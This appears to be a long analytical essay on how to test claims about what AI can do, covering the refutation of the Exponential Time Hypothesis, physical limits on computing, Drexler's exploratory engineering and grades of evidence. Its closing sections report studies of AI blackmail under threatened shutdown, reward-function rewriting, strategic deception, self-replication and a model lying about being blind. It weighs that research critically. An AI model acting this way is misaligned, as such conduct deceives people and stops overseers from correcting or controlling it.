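An NP-hard problem is impossible to solve quickly unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, which almost no computer scientist believes but nobody has disproved. Many of the claims computer scientists make about hard problems include a similar "unless" condition, and one of the best known of these conditions was met in October 2026.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about how long it takes to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem starts with n variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The task is to determine whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent to a fraction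 of n. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some constant c above zero, every method needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

People who believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) were wrong. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes the algorithm that OpenAI announced the same month. The exponent in its running time grows roughly as n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, though that version proves a slightly weaker bound. SETH, a stronger hypothesis, implies ETH, so it is also false.

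ETH was one of three conjectures that Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch had called widely believed in an unpublished draft about two years earlier. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) recounts that all three had now been disproved. Another concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, where the best known running time grew as the square of the list's length. Anthropic reduced that exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Gasarch scored himself "1-for-4" because a fourth conjecture he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

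Gasarch's first reason for believing these conjectures, in his draft, was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and found none. He noted that this was not mathematical evidence. This is the same kind of evidence as a failure to find a contradiction. Its strength depends on who has been looking, and in 2026 AI systems began looking too.

Public reports of a result also tend to leave out its conditions. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that nobody can substantially speed up the standard way of counting the edits that turn one text into another, "unless SETH is false", as their title put it. By early 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi was complaining about press reports that such a speedup was simply impossible. Fortnow, replying to Vardi in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), admitted that nobody could be completely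 sure of SETH but thought a disproof unlikely in the near future. SETH was disproved ten years later. The claim about edits may still be true, but Backurs and Indyk's proof no longer supports it.

Neither of the proofs about AI used ETH. The proof about harm rests on Turing's theorem, which doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, so nothing discovered in 2026 or later can undo it. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on NP-hardness, so they need only the weaker assumption that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm (strictly, not even one that makes random choices). P versus NP is still open, and OpenAI's algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general. But if P and NP differ, it follows only that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n, which could still be far slower than exponential growth. To call that time "astronomical", as they do, requires a further assumption like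 ETH that specifies how much faster it grows. Gasarch suggests a weaker replacement for ETH that would still give astronomical numbers, and so far nobody has refuted it.

All this should probably make us slightly less confident that P and NP differ. Another of Gasarch's reasons for believing they do is that a fast method for 3-SAT would immediately give fast methods for every problem in NP. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow still expects a solution to the P versus NP problem to need techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also says that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years.

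The refutation changed almost nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility on problems with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2 to the power 266 atoms. An algorithm that most experts thought couldn't exist does exist, but no computer will ever be large enough to benefit from it. People who hear that AI has overturned an impossibility should ask at what size the new method starts to help.

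### What the brain shows

The usual reason for saying that physics allows human-level AI is that brains already do human-level thinking. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of nature allow an object of that mass and power to think at that level.

The conclusion is about as secure as anything in this debate, but it is about objects in general. It covers machines too, unless some law of nature makes brain tissue special. Extending it to software on ordinary chips requires the further assumption that a digital computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for thinking. Most researchers believe this, often because of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which is roughly the claim that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process. That principle has not been proved, so the argument for chips is a bit weaker than the argument for machines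 of some kind.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because intelligence comes from complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They reject the reply based on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. They may be right that nobody will ever have a model that predicts what a given person will do next, but a machine can do a job without modelling the people who used to do it. A chess program beats grandmasters by finding better moves, without predicting theirs. To rule out machine intelligence, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the work itself needs something no machine can have, and the brain is a counterexample to that claim unless they mean only digital machines.

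They also argue that high scores on AI tests mislead, partly because the answers leak into the training data. That complaint is often fair, but leakage can't explain the refutation of ETH, because there was no existing answer to leak.

### How much room physics leaves

Physics also sets limits on computing, and we can compare the brain with them. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that temperature, a device running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

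Nobody knows how much computing the brain does. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain at its tasks. Most of his estimates fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, and he thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, is a reasonable example of a current chip, though newer ones perform somewhat better.

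| | Operations per second | Power in watts | Joules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit on the brain's power | 7 × 10²¹ (bit erasures) | 20 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Brain, Carlsmith's low figure | 10¹³ | 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Brain, Carlsmith's middle figure | 10¹⁵ | 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Brain, Carlsmith's high figure | 10¹⁷ | 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

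The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because a chip's "operation" here is a 16-bit calculation, which involves erasing many bits. Even if we allow a thousand erasures per operation, the chip uses over 100,000 times the minimum energy, so physics allows hardware to become much more efficient. On the middle figure, the brain is about 20 times as efficient as the chip, but on the low figure the chip is more efficient.

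Simulating a brain is a different and harder task than matching what it can do, because copying every detail of a physical process usually takes far more computing than the process itself does. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a simulation detailed enough to follow the electrical behaviour inside each neuron would take about 10²² operations a second. Landauer's limit allows the brain fewer bit erasures a second than that, so the brain can't be doing that much computing in any useful sense.

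(Landauer's limit isn't the last word, either. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing information by keeping every step reversible. Colder machines also have a lower limit, although cooling them takes energy.)

None of these limits is close to the human level. The brain is limited by biology, because it has to fit inside a skull and run on food, and its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second. Neither a machine that did what a good researcher's brain does ten times faster, nor a thousand such machines working together, would break any law of nature. A 100-megawatt data centre has five million times the brain's power supply. So if physics allows human-level thinking in a machine, it almost certainly allows thinking above that level too.

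It is harder to say how much better AI could become, because more computing power helps with some tasks much less than others. When 3-SAT is solved by trying every assignment, doubling the computing power makes room for only one more variable. A drug trial takes months however fast its analysts think. These limits are reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could do anything it liked, but they don't show that AI would stop improving at the human level or at any other particular level.

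The argument from the brain also gives no date, price or method. Birds showed that flight in a heavy body was physically possible, but they were just as good evidence in 1500, four centuries before the first airplanes, as in 1900. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a single B200 already carries out about twice as many operations a second as the brain needs, but buying one doesn't provide the abilities of a scientist. His figures assume the right software, and finding that is a question about designs and routes. The 20 watts cover the running of an adult brain, but not the evolution that produced its design or the twenty-odd years of growing up and schooling that trained it.

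### AI research without human help

What do these tests do to the claim that AI could do AI research without human help? On the side of logic, the theorem about harm comes closest to an objection. An AI that designs its own successor would like to know what the successor will do, and no general procedure can tell it that for every possible program. But human researchers are in the same position and do research anyway, by testing particular models and accepting some risk of error. The theorem rules out a researcher who is never wrong about any program, and nobody has ever needed one. (It does mean that an AI can't promise, on the strength of some universal check, that whatever it builds will be safe.)

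Even a repaired version of the argument from van Rooij and colleagues would not apply to this claim. Their argument concerns machines that behave like people, but an automated researcher only has to get results, and it might choose experiments in a way that no human would.

No theorem rules out designing something more intelligent than oneself, though some people feel that this is impossible. Evolution has no intelligence, and it produced humans.

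There is now some direct evidence too, from a field close to AI research. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the company's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 16 October with "no human input", using about 14 million output tokens (fragments of text). People then worked with Claude on the presentation. This shows that there is no contradiction in a machine doing original research at a level experts respect, but not that a machine can do all of AI research, where many questions have answers that a proof checker can't verify.

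For claims about physics, a whole laboratory is a better example than one brain, because no single person does all the research that goes into a modern AI system. The brains of five thousand researchers use 100 kilowatts in total, which is very little compared with the power AI companies already use for computing. The experiments need far more power, but they need it whether people or AI systems run them.

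Automated AI research easily passes the tests of logic and physics, so it is almost certainly possible in principle. It would also have passed both in 1950, when Turing was already asking whether machines could think but nobody could have built one that did research.

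## Testing whether something could be engineered in principle

A claim of theoretical engineering possibility needs a design, or at least a route to one, that somebody can judge before anyone can build the machine. In 1950 nobody had even a paper design for a machine that did research, so critics had nothing to check. Eric Drexler's exploratory engineering is a method for judging such designs. It has had one long test, in an acrimonious debate over molecular manufacturing, and many of the same arguments now come up about AI.

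### One workable design, with room to spare

Nick Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, compares the method to the theory of computing, in which people work out what computers can and can't do and leave building them to others. The exploratory engineer uses only thoroughly tested science. Szabo therefore excludes wormholes, because the physics is too new, and much better long-range weather forecasts, because they would need a theory that nobody had. The design also needs wide safety margins, since nobody can build a prototype and correct it. It may be slow or inefficient as long as it works, because the aim is to set a lower bound on what people could achieve. The result doesn't show when or whether anyone will build it.

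Drexler explains in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that an exploratory engineer chooses parts whose behaviour people can calculate, even if no laboratory can make them yet, while someone who plans to build a device next year chooses parts that a laboratory can make. For molecular machines, the exploratory engineer chooses stiff, diamond-like solids. These are much easier to model than floppy proteins, but Drexler admits that they will be among the hardest materials to make.

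His 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes desktop factories in which tiny machines hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points, so that every atom in the product ends up where the designer wanted it. Heat is an obvious threat, because it makes everything that small shake. Drexler calculates how far a tip typically strays from its position, using the thermal energy kT and the tip's stiffness s, in newtons per metre:

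√(kT / s) = √(4.1 × 10⁻²¹ / 20) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres

The reaction still happens in the right place if the tip is off by about ten times that distance. Pushing the tip that far takes more than 50 times the thermal energy, and heat almost never supplies that much to one part at one moment. Drexler estimates that machines could keep such errors to about one in 10¹⁵ operations.

A hidden flaw could still ruin any particular design. Drexler's answer is to count the alternatives, in a calculation that Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out. Suppose a machine needs five subsystems, such as a motor and a vacuum pump. Engineers know ten ways to make each, and every one has a 50% chance of working. The chance that each subsystem has at least one version that works is

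(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.995

With only one option per subsystem, the chance would be about 3%. But the 0.995 assumes that the ten options fail independently. If each subsystem also has a separate 10% chance that all ten options fail together, for example because they rely on the same untested idea and it turns out to be wrong, the figure drops to about 59%.

### Fingers, water and black boxes

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, wrote in his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that we would "never" see Drexler's tiny robots. He argued that a robot would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them.

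*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the two men's letters on whether such machines could be built. Drexler wrote that none of his designs had the fingers Smalley had objected to, and that enzymes manage precise chemistry without them. Smalley agreed about enzymes, but replied that they work only in water and can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes. He said conveyors and arms would bring molecules together without a solvent, and holding them in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his final letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything more than "a very, very short list".

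The argument about fingers fails because it rules out a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed, and showing that something can never be built requires an argument against every design. The complaint about the list is much better, because anyone who claims that known science supports a design has to say which reactions it would use and why they would work. Smalley wanted that chemistry, and Drexler offered calculations instead. But Smalley then took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that the idea couldn't work, which doesn't follow. Freitas and Merkle quote Smalley's own remark from 2000 that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong".

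The physicist Richard Jones made a more careful case in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He found no obvious errors in the book and no obvious conflict with physical law. But many vital parts were "black boxes", which Drexler had described by what they should do without fully working out how. Jones also thought that supporters underestimated how strongly surfaces stick together at that scale and how much random motion would jostle the parts. He saw a huge gap between existing tools and the first factory, and even supporters disagreed about how to cross it. Living cells prove that molecular machines are possible, as Jones says, but they work on quite different principles, so they give little support to Drexler's design.

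Jones suggested several flaws in Drexler's analysis, though nobody has shown that any of them is fatal. *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, a later page from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that nobody has suggested a flaw.

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council committee's report to the US Congress, accepted that the arguments used established science but found them hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. It concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It added that showing a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it. These findings undercut Drexler's lower bound, which is largely a claim about error rates, speed and efficiency. They don't refute him, since something can be feasible before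 anybody can predict it.

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson says that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, but he objects to Drexler's later suggestion that the technology may arrive suddenly, perhaps soon. The same engineering results would fit steady progress over several centuries. Hanson warns against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". In 2013 he guessed that the field had come 10% to 30% of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go, though at a steady pace those percentages would leave about 60 to 240 years. By contrast, Jones quotes an advocacy group that, around 2004, thought a working fabricator plausible within a decade.

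*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) describes experiments in moving single atoms. In 1990 IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and in 2003 a Japanese group used a microscope tip to pick up single silicon atoms and put them down again. The silicon experiment shows that atoms don't always stick to the tool. But at the time of the review, nobody had built a motor this way, let alone an assembler. So more than thirty years after the book appeared, molecular manufacturing looks physically possible, but nobody has shown that known science supports a buildable design.

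### A denial that failed and a design nobody built

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists split nuclei by firing charged particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. This ruled out getting power by the method he knew, but it didn't show that no other method could work.

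Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in The Times and soon thought of another method. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off two more, and the process would keep itself going.

Szilard had no workable design either, because he didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. People who tell this story to show that experts shouldn't say "never" often leave this out. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and neither worked. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent, that maintaining it no longer seemed necessary. The next month he learned that two chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he cabled the Admiralty to disregard the letter.

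So in 1933 a chain reaction was physically possible, but known science didn't yet support a way to build one. An exploratory engineer would have had to reject the idea until 1939, because it depended on a discovery. The first reactor ran in December 1942. It took only four years to get from no known route to a working machine, which should worry anyone who relies on exploratory engineering for early warning. (Drexler likened his own studies to the chain-reaction calculations that came before the Manhattan Project. But by 1939 physicists had observed fission in the laboratory, and he had no comparable experiment behind him.)

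Some designs look sound for decades and never get built. In 1960, the Russian engineer Yuri Artsutanov proposed the space elevator, a cable that would hang from a satellite down to the equator so that vehicles could climb into orbit. The mechanics work, but the cable would have to support its own weight over thousands of kilometres, and nobody can make a long cable that strong. The National Research Council compared Drexler's work both to early rocket theory, which succeeded, and to the space elevator, which in 2006 still relied on "hypothetical" materials.

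Project Orion needed no such material. It was an American plan from the late 1950s for a spaceship propelled by a series of nuclear explosions, and in 1959 its engineers flew a small model propelled by chemical explosives. In 1963 the United States signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The funding ended soon afterwards, and nobody built the ship.

### Carrying the method over to AI

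Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, proposed using the method to predict hazards from future AI systems. They start from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable way the world might be, gives more weight to the simpler ones, learns from what it observes and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need infinite computation, so they rely on finite versions that are precise enough for proofs. In 2011, for example, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of agent like this would take control of their own input signals instead of earning rewards in the intended way. Rats in experiments from the 1950s did something similar when they kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits and stopped eating.

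Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they are stretching Drexler's definition and that their models might not lead to useful designs. Drexler asks whether people could build a system, while Muehlhauser and Hibbard ask how it would behave if built. Even the finite versions of their models don't help answer Drexler's question, because an agent that has ten possible actions at each step and looks 100 steps ahead has to compare 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proofs are useful evidence about what a system would tend to do (its propensity), but they give no practical lower bound on what AI could achieve.

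Modern AI fits the method badly because people train it instead of designing it part by part. A bridge designer can calculate the load on every beam, but the developers of a language model choose only its general structure, data and training goal, and training then sets billions of numbers. Developers can't work out beforehand whether the result will be able to pick a good research question, and nobody knows what a tenfold safety margin in research judgement would mean. Neural networks are easy to make, given enough money, but very hard to model, which is the reverse of Drexler's machines.

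Training can also produce abilities that an exploratory engineer would have to leave out. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which had learned from decades of weather records, beat the leading conventional system on most measures up to ten days ahead, without any new theory of the atmosphere. Szabo's rules gave no way to foresee this improvement, though these weren't the dramatic long-range forecasts he had in mind. A bound on AI's abilities based only on designs we can analyse may therefore be far too low.

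### What stands in for a design

Whole brain emulation comes closest to a real design. The plan is to scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a model of its neurons and their connections, and run the model on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap broke this into stages and listed the scanning, software and computing that each would need. Nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks, because the model would copy it. But part of the design is still unspecified, because nobody knows how much detail the copy needs. By 2024 researchers had mapped the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. The roadmap gives a decent reason to think that some route exists. But it can't be used to predict when AI will do research, because the AI systems that now do some of it aren't copies of brains.

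Other forecasts used the brain only to estimate how much computing power AI would need. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. He estimated that human-level intelligence needs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Supercomputers had passed the lower figure by 2005 and the higher one by 2018. Human-level AI did not arrive with either machine, so the hardware forecast was right but was little help in predicting when the software would follow. His deadline is still seven years away, and after what AI did in 2026 it seems much less eccentric than it did in 1998.

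Scaling laws are better evidence than most trend lines, because researchers can test them on small models before they pay for a big one. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. As developers use more computing, C, the loss falls smoothly, roughly as

L(C) = a × C⁻ᵇ + c

where researchers find a, b and c by fitting the results of smaller models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. This is about as near as AI developers get to an engineer's calculation. But nobody has a formula that leads from loss to the ability to choose a good research problem, and OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict. The curve is also only an observed pattern, which could break at a larger scale. People who bet on scaling around 2020 have still done much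 better than those who expected progress to stall, though part of the later progress came from reasoning models, which the original curves didn't cover.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala argued from human expertise because AI research had no precise theory of how machines acquire abilities. Experts build detailed mental models of their field through practice and feedback. In one of his examples, a firefighting lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because the fire wasn't behaving like a kitchen fire. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known was there. Sotala thinks AI could substantially improve on people at recognising such patterns and simulating what will happen next, despite real limits to prediction. He concludes that it "cannot be ruled out" that AI will develop significant real-world abilities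 in a fairly short time.

The title asks about feasibility, but the conclusion is epistemic and doesn't supply a route. The discussion of feedback is more useful. Chess masters and weather forecasters get quick, clear feedback and become real experts, while stockbrokers and court judges mostly don't. AI has likewise done very well where a computer can check the answer, as with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But it may take years to find out whether a research programme was a good choice.

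### A checklist, applied to AI research

These questions help in judging a claim that people could engineer something in principle:

1. Does every step rest on science that somebody has already tested?
2. Is there at least one complete design or route, with no black boxes?
3. Do calculations or tests show that each part works, with a margin larger than the likely error?
4. If a part fails, are there alternatives that wouldn't fail for the same reason?
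5. Is there a path from existing tools to the first working version?
6. Does the best objection apply to every design, or only to some?

Accepting the claim requires good answers to the first five questions, although a working example of a part can replace a calculation. Rejecting it requires an objection that covers every design. Many claims will meet neither standard and should stay open. Molecular manufacturing is one of them, because it has black boxes and no agreed path, but no objection rules out every design.

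Whether AI systems could do AI research without human help is also still open, but the case that they could is much stronger. Most of the parts already exist in working systems, and the main gap is judgement about which problems deserve the effort. Developers could train models on records of which past projects succeeded. They could also make up for poor judgement by having thousands of agents test ideas cheaply and keeping whatever works. But both approaches need feedback, which is slow and expensive to get when an idea can only be proven in a full-size model, so they might both fail for the same reason. Brain emulation would avoid that problem, but it is much further off.

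The path from existing tools is fairly clear, because companies can keep extending systems they already run. No objection from logic or physics applies to every design. These points make it reasonable to think that known methods will probably be enough, but they don't establish it, because the missing part could be the hardest. A laboratory could test this by letting AI choose half of its research projects for a year, letting people choose the other half, and comparing the results.

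## Testing whether it can be done soon, and by whom

Claims about the near future are easier to check than claims about what physics or engineering allows, because they concern particular people with particular equipment. They are also easy to leave vague, so anyone who claims that somebody could do something soon should be able to say who would do it, what it would cost them, by when they could do it, how reliably it would work, and what defences it would have to get past.

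The actor matters because access to AI is unequal. AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they run them on far more computing power than customers can buy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford puts the difference in computing at roughly 10,000 times, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). So evidence that Anthropic can do something isn't evidence that a criminal gang can. Cost also limits who can do something. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with research agents used about $18,000 of computing, which many small companies could afford if they had a model as good. A date makes a claim checkable, so OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is useful however likely OpenAI is to meet it.

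People most often forget to check reliability. METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Its headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about an hour by that standard, but only about 15 minutes when METR required 80% success. Errors also compound over longer jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a ten-step job 60% of the time and a hundred-step job less than 1% of the time, unless it corrects its own mistakes.

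Defences also vary. A model that can break into a neglected computer may fail against a bank that updates its software and monitors its network.

A detailed version of the claim about AI research might be that by the end of 2029, Anthropic will be able to go from choosing a research question to training a better model with nobody directing the work. This would cost no more than the company's research does now, and it would succeed often enough that its models keep improving. Defences hardly matter to this claim, since the company would be automating its own research on purpose.

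### Grading the evidence

The weakest useful evidence is a demonstration in an artificial setting. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers had 16 models play an office assistant that was about to be shut down and had access to compromising emails, and many of them resorted to blackmail. The experiment showed that a model can write such a message, but it did not measure how often a model working as an office assistant would do so in real use.

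A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, is better because it lets people compare models over time. The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of METR's results for programming. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Luck can't explain a trend like that. But benchmarks can only include tasks that are defined clearly enough to score, which often excludes real work.

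A controlled trial is the best way to find out how much a model helps people, because it assigns the help at random. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers a list of real tasks and let them use AI on a random half. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a later round, programmers tended to hold back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so METR (2026) thinks the newer estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Trials go out of date quickly, and they get harder to run once people don't want to work without the tool.

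Records of ordinary use are more realistic because they describe work done in real settings. One example is Anthropic's figure for the share of its research and development that AI does with light supervision. But the company that holds the records usually decides what to count and what to publish, and there is no comparison group.

An incident is a real event that affects people outside the experiment. It proves that something can happen and is the hardest evidence to dispute, but it is often the worst documented. A single incident is also not enough to estimate how often such events happen.

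This ranking is mostly about realism, so a higher grade isn't always better evidence. For example, we learn more about how much AI speeds up programmers from one careful trial than from even many incidents.

### Nineteen studies of loss of control

Evidence of the same grade can also vary a lot in quality. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, scored 19 studies that people cite when they warn about losing control of AI. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, and they focus on systems that resist correction to gain or keep power. They used published accounts of how this might happen to identify eight properties that an AI system would need. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments.

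Three of the researchers scored each assessment separately on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, such as deception and not just obedience to a prompt. Content validity is about whether it covers the whole property or only a corner of it. External validity is about whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. A fixed rule then turned the three scores into a verdict on the study:

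- Any "insufficient" score makes the evidence speculative, whichever way it points.
- With no "insufficient" score and at least two "reasonable" ones, the property is highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study found evidence against it.
- In all other cases the property is weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

A property counts as highly plausible overall only if at least one study reaches that level and none gives even weak evidence against it. When weak studies for and against a property balance, it counts as speculative. Uuk and colleagues also worked out what stricter and more generous scorers would have concluded.

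| Property | What the AI does | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Strict to generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans, acts and uses tools by itself | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copies itself and keeps the copies running | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
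| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how people score its work | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows and uses facts about itself and its situation | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
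| Strategic deception | Misleads people or other models to get something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues sum up the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". They don't calculate this from the eight verdicts, because nobody has a tested account of how the properties would combine.

The main weakness was external validity, on which no assessment scored "reasonable". In one reward-hacking study, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate it. The result is striking, but developers may never train a model on such a series. The only assessment with two "reasonable" scores counted against a property, because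 its models failed tests of situational awareness.

The rule has some odd effects. Goal misgeneralization gets the same verdict from one study that strategic deception gets from seven, so the verdicts alone don't show that deception has much the broadest support. It is also the only property that stays weakly plausible under strict scoring. And the scoring is partly a matter of taste. All three researchers agreed on 60% of the scores, and the usual measure of agreement, Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. (Kappa comes out low when nearly every score is the same, and most of these were "caution". A measure designed for that situation gave 0.67.)

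Uuk and colleagues stress that "weakly plausible" grades the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability, so it should not be read as "unlikely". They also warn that the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so later models may be able to do more than the verdicts suggest. Their choice of influential studies probably favoured dramatic findings, but the verdicts were still modest.

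They also warn that better evidence may be unsafe to gather. The realistic way to find out whether a model can spread across the internet is to let it try, and no responsible laboratory would do that. So the evidence about the most dangerous properties may stay weak even if the danger is real. This is a fair point, but anyone could use it to excuse a lack of evidence for any frightening claim. The argument is strongest when researchers have tested for the less dangerous parts of a capability and found them.

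### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability, what a system is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A model might try to avoid being shut down without knowing which command to block, or it might block the command perfectly when told to but never do so otherwise. A system is worrying when it has both the ability and the tendency.

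Capabilities and propensities need different tests. A single clear success shows a capability, while a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. A propensity is a frequency, so measuring it takes many runs in ordinary conditions, and rare behaviour is hard to rule out. If an agent shows no misbehaviour in 1,000 representative runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Customers who ran that agent a million times a day could see as many as about 3,000 cases.

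Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, has often claimed that models have a propensity to scheme when the evidence showed something weaker. They compare it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim until he reviewed the videos and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in the work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and too much talk of what models "want" or "understand".

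They give the example of GPT-4, which hired a worker through a website and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. In the blackmail experiment, the script closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. They point out that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be harmless at home. In the shutdown experiments, a model gets conflicting instructions to finish a task and to let itself be shut down. As a control, they suggest giving it conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its responses are just as inconsistent about dessert, the inconsistency about shutdown is not a sign of a will to survive.

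The critics' case against claims about propensity is strong, because a scenario with only one way out can't show how often a model would choose it if there were others. They don't say that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

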